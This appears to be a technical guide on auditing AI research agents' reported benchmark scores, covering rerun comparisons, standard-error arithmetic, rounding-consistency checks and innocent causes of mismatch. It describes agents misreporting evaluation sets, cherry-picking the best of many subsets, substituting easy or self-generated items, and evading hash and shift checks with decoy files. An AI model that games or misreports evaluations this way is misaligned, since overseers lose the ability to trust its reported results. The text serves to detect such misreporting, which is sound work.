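Sometimes the auditor has the trained model and a log of its predictions but not the items it made them on. The auditor can then run the model on the claimed set and compare its predictions with those in the log.

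Reruns rarely agree perfectly, because graphics processors can round differently from run to run and language models often sample their answers at random. The auditor should therefore run the model twice on the claimed set first. Suppose those two runs give the same class for 98% of items, but the log agrees with either of them on only 54%. With ten equally common classes, predictions for unrelated items would agree about 10% of the time. If a share s of the logged predictions belongs to other items, the expected agreement is

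98% × (1 − s) + 10% × s

and 54% corresponds to s = 0.5. A log with half of its rows out of order would give the same figure, so the auditor should rule that out before concluding that half of the items came from elsewhere.

The model's mistakes are especially useful for telling a genuine log from an invented one. Suppose the model is right on 92% of 10,000 items, and someone invents a log by copying the true labels and changing a random 8% of them. The invented log would agree with a rerun on about 85% of all items, and the disagreement might be mistaken for noise in the model. But of the 800 items the rerun gets wrong, the invented log would have the same wrong answer on only about seven, while a genuine log would have it on most of them.

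If the log has lost both its order and its identifiers, full probabilities may still identify individual images. Two different images seldom have the same ten class probabilities to six decimals, unless both sets of probabilities are so extreme that they round to a 1 and nine zeros. If the log has only predicted classes in unknown order, the auditor can only compare their overall distribution, which is black-box shift detection. A clear difference shows that the model, the items or the processing changed, but another set with the same mix of classes could easily go undetected.

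### With only a score, compare it with a rerun

Suppose an agent reports 95% accuracy on "a random 2,000" of a benchmark's 10,000 items. The auditor runs the same model on all 10,000 and gets 92%. Could random sampling alone explain the three-point gap?

The null hypothesis is that the agent drew its 2,000 items at random, without repeats, from these particular 10,000. The auditor knows the model's result on every one of them: 9,200 right and 800 wrong. A random draw of 2,000 would contain about 160 of the wrong ones, and the reported score implies 100. If p is the accuracy on all N items and n is the size of the subset, then

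standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

The second fraction is the finite-population correction. It makes the standard error smaller because the subset is part of the set that the auditor has already measured, so the two scores can't drift apart as freely as scores from two separate samples. Here the formula gives

√( 0.92 × 0.08/2,000 × 8,000/9,999 ) = 0.0054

or 0.54 points. The gap of 3 points is 5.5 standard errors, and a random draw would reach 95% less than once in ten million times. If "95%" is a rounded figure, the true score could be as low as 94.5%, but that is still 4.6 standard errors above the rerun.

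The correction depends heavily on how much of the set the agent claims to have used.

| Items in the random subset | Standard error | Gap from 92% that chance exceeds only 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.18 points | 2.3 points |
| 2,000 | 0.54 points | 1.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.27 points | 0.5 points |
| 9,000 | 0.09 points | 0.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0 | Any gap |

An agent that claims to have used all 10,000 items should report exactly the auditor's score, apart from randomness in the model. If the agent claims to have collected 2,000 new items from the same source, the finite-population formula doesn't apply. Both samples then vary by chance, so the standard error rises to 0.66 points and the same gap is 4.5 standard errors.

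#### What the gap proves

If both runs used the same model and scoring, the gap makes it very unlikely that the agent evaluated on a random subset of the claimed set. The gap doesn't show what the agent did instead. The agent may have chosen easy items, used another dataset or generated its own.

Swapping just 60 wrong items for right ones in the 2,000-item subset raises the score from 92% to 95%. A shift test on the images could easily miss this, because only 3% of the subset changes. Suppose the average of some feature differs by a full standard deviation between the items the model gets right and those it gets wrong. A test comparing that feature's average in the 2,000 chosen items and the 8,000 others would detect the selection only about a third of the time. Comparing scores is far more sensitive here because it measures accuracy, which the selection changed directly.

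An agent can produce smaller gaps by scoring many random subsets and reporting the best. About one in 30 random subsets of 2,000 reaches 93%, so an agent that scored 30 of them would quite often have a 93% to report. The reported subset would not be a random draw, because the agent chose it for its score.

A gap in accuracy is weaker evidence if the auditor has to retrain the model, because accuracy varies between training runs. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and adding the sampling error raises it to 1.25. The same three-point gap is now only 2.4 standard errors, which justifies investigating further but is too weak to support an accusation.

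#### How often reruns fail for other reasons

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, tested a version of this check on 60 papers from five automated research systems. They ran the official evaluation program five times on each paper's submitted code and accepted the reported score if it was within 1% of the rerun score, or within three standard deviations where the program's own results varied more. The tasks were optimisation problems, such as routing data cheaply between cloud regions, so there was no test set for an agent to swap.

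Even so, 18 of the 60 scores failed to match. Some mismatches had innocent causes: helper files missing from the submission, a patched copy of the evaluation program, and random variation of 2% to 3% in one task. Others came from misreporting. In four papers by one system, the score chosen at the writing stage came from a different experiment than the submitted code. One of those papers reported 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79. A mismatch alone is therefore poor evidence of a substituted dataset.

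Their 1% tolerance also needs adapting before it is used on a subset. For a model that scores 92%, it allows a difference of 0.92 points. The score on a random subset of 500 items would fall outside that tolerance about 44% of the time.

A matching score does not prove that an agent evaluated on the set it reports, since any set of similar difficulty would give a similar score. Shen and colleagues reproduced the reported scores of 33 repositories, and 8 of those still had a mismatch between report and code.

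### Could the claimed set have produced this score?

An even quicker check needs no rerun. Accuracy on 500 items is a whole number divided by 500, so it can change only in steps of 0.2 percentage points. It can be 95.2% (476 right) or 95.4% (477 right), but not 95.3%. If an agent evaluated once, rounded normally and reports 95.3% on a 500-item set, it has made a mistake somewhere.

The contradiction depends on those conditions. The average of three runs on 500 items moves in steps of 0.07 points and can round to 95.3%. Cutting off digits instead of rounding also adds uncertainty. *mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes a software package for such checks, allows for an error of one full unit in the last digit when a score may be truncated. Under that rule, 95.4% is close enough to 95.3% that the two don't contradict each other.

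The check also stops working for large sets. With 1,000 or more items, any percentage given to one decimal place is possible, and with 10,000 or more, any percentage given to two decimal places is possible.

Auditors may want to infer the number of items from the scores. Suppose an agent claims 10,000 items, but its scores are 95.2%, 94.6% and 93.8%, all multiples of 0.2. A set of 500 items would produce this pattern, but so can rounding. A score from 10,000 items, rounded to one decimal, lands on an even tenth about half the time, so three in a row happen by chance about one time in eight. Ten in a row would happen about once in a thousand times and would be worth questioning. The check is much stronger with two decimals, because only one value in 20 is a multiple of 0.20. A score rounded to a whole percentage, such as 95%, is consistent with 20, 500 or 10,000 items.

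#### Using several scores together

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) develops this idea into a method for tasks with two classes. Its program considers every possible number of correct answers in each class and checks whether any combination gives all the reported scores after rounding. If none does, either the scores or the description of the test set must be wrong. The check is arithmetic, so it has no false alarm rate.

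For example, suppose a report describes a test set of 100 patients with a disease and 400 without. It gives a sensitivity of 0.90 (the share of sick patients the model detects), a specificity of 0.95 (the share of healthy patients it clears) and an accuracy of 0.95. The model must have been right on 90 sick patients and 378 to 382 healthy ones, or 468 to 472 of the 500, so the accuracy must round to 0.94. The three reported scores therefore can't all come from the set described, though they could come from one with far fewer sick patients.

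Fazekas and Kovács had already used an early form of the method on software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They estimated from the published scores how many pixels each evaluation had included. An analysis of more than 100 papers then showed that most had ranked methods by scores that were not directly comparable, even though all the researchers had used the same test images. This is the closest published precedent for identifying the evaluation set from scores alone, and the papers analyzed were by human authors.

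### Innocent explanations

Before concluding that an agent misreported its evaluation set, the auditor should rule out ordinary causes.

| Cause | What the auditor sees | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Another version of the benchmark | Most items match, with a few missing, added or relabelled | Hash the used set against every published release |
| Another split | Almost no items match the named split, and nearly all match a different one | Hash against the training and validation splits too |
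| Preprocessing | File hashes differ, but near-duplicates pair up one to one | Process the claimed set in the same way and rerun |
| A limit in the loading code | The used set is the first part of the file, or lacks the longest texts | Read the loader's settings and warnings |
| Different scoring code | Items and predictions match, but the score differs | Score the logged predictions with the official program |
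| A damaged or different model file | Items match, but predictions don't | Hash the model file |

Versions can differ by only a few items, as those of CIFAR-10.1 do. People often cause confusion by not naming the split. For example, "ImageNet accuracy" usually means accuracy on the validation set, since the organisers keep the test labels private. The last row also has a real example in one of the repositories that Shen and colleagues examined, where the reported image-quality score was 32.24 and their rerun gave 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so Shen and colleagues recorded the rerun as blocked rather than as a contradiction.

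If a mismatch has an innocent cause, the agent was not being deceptive, but the report may still need correcting. Reporting a validation score as a test score is an error even if the agent mixed up the splits by accident.

### Evidence that the agent supplies

Every check so far assumes that the files, logs or predictions are what the agent says they are. If the agent chose them, the auditor may only be testing whether the agent's account is consistent.

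Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that checked whether each number in a report traced back to the agent's results file and run log. The program flagged all 49 reports in which these sources disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all of them. A language model from a different vendor, reading the same material, flagged 23 of those 25, but only 21 for a sound reason.

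Hashing has the same gap. An agent can keep an exact copy of the claimed set in its folder while its code reads another file, and the hash will still match. The match proves only that the agent had the claimed set, and only a record of the run can show which data it used. Shift tests are also vulnerable, because an agent can evaluate on something else and then send 500 "representative" items drawn from the claimed set.

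The auditor should control as much of the evidence as possible by downloading the claimed set from its publisher and picking any spot-check items at random. Better still, the auditor can run the agent's unmodified evaluation code in a clean environment that contains only the claimed set, and log every file the code opens. Code that generates its own data would then open no evaluation file. For future evaluations, the auditor can withhold the labels and calculate the score from the agent's predictions, as machine-learning competitions do. The agent then can't choose which items count, though it could still submit predictions it obtained some other way.

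These precautions need working code and data, which many agents don't leave behind. Shen and colleagues classed repositories without them as unverifiable, separately from inconsistent ones. The results of Alfaqeeh and colleagues support that choice. In a held-out sample, their strict program for tracing reported numbers to their sources could not confirm 31 results, but human checkers then found a proper source for 19 of them.
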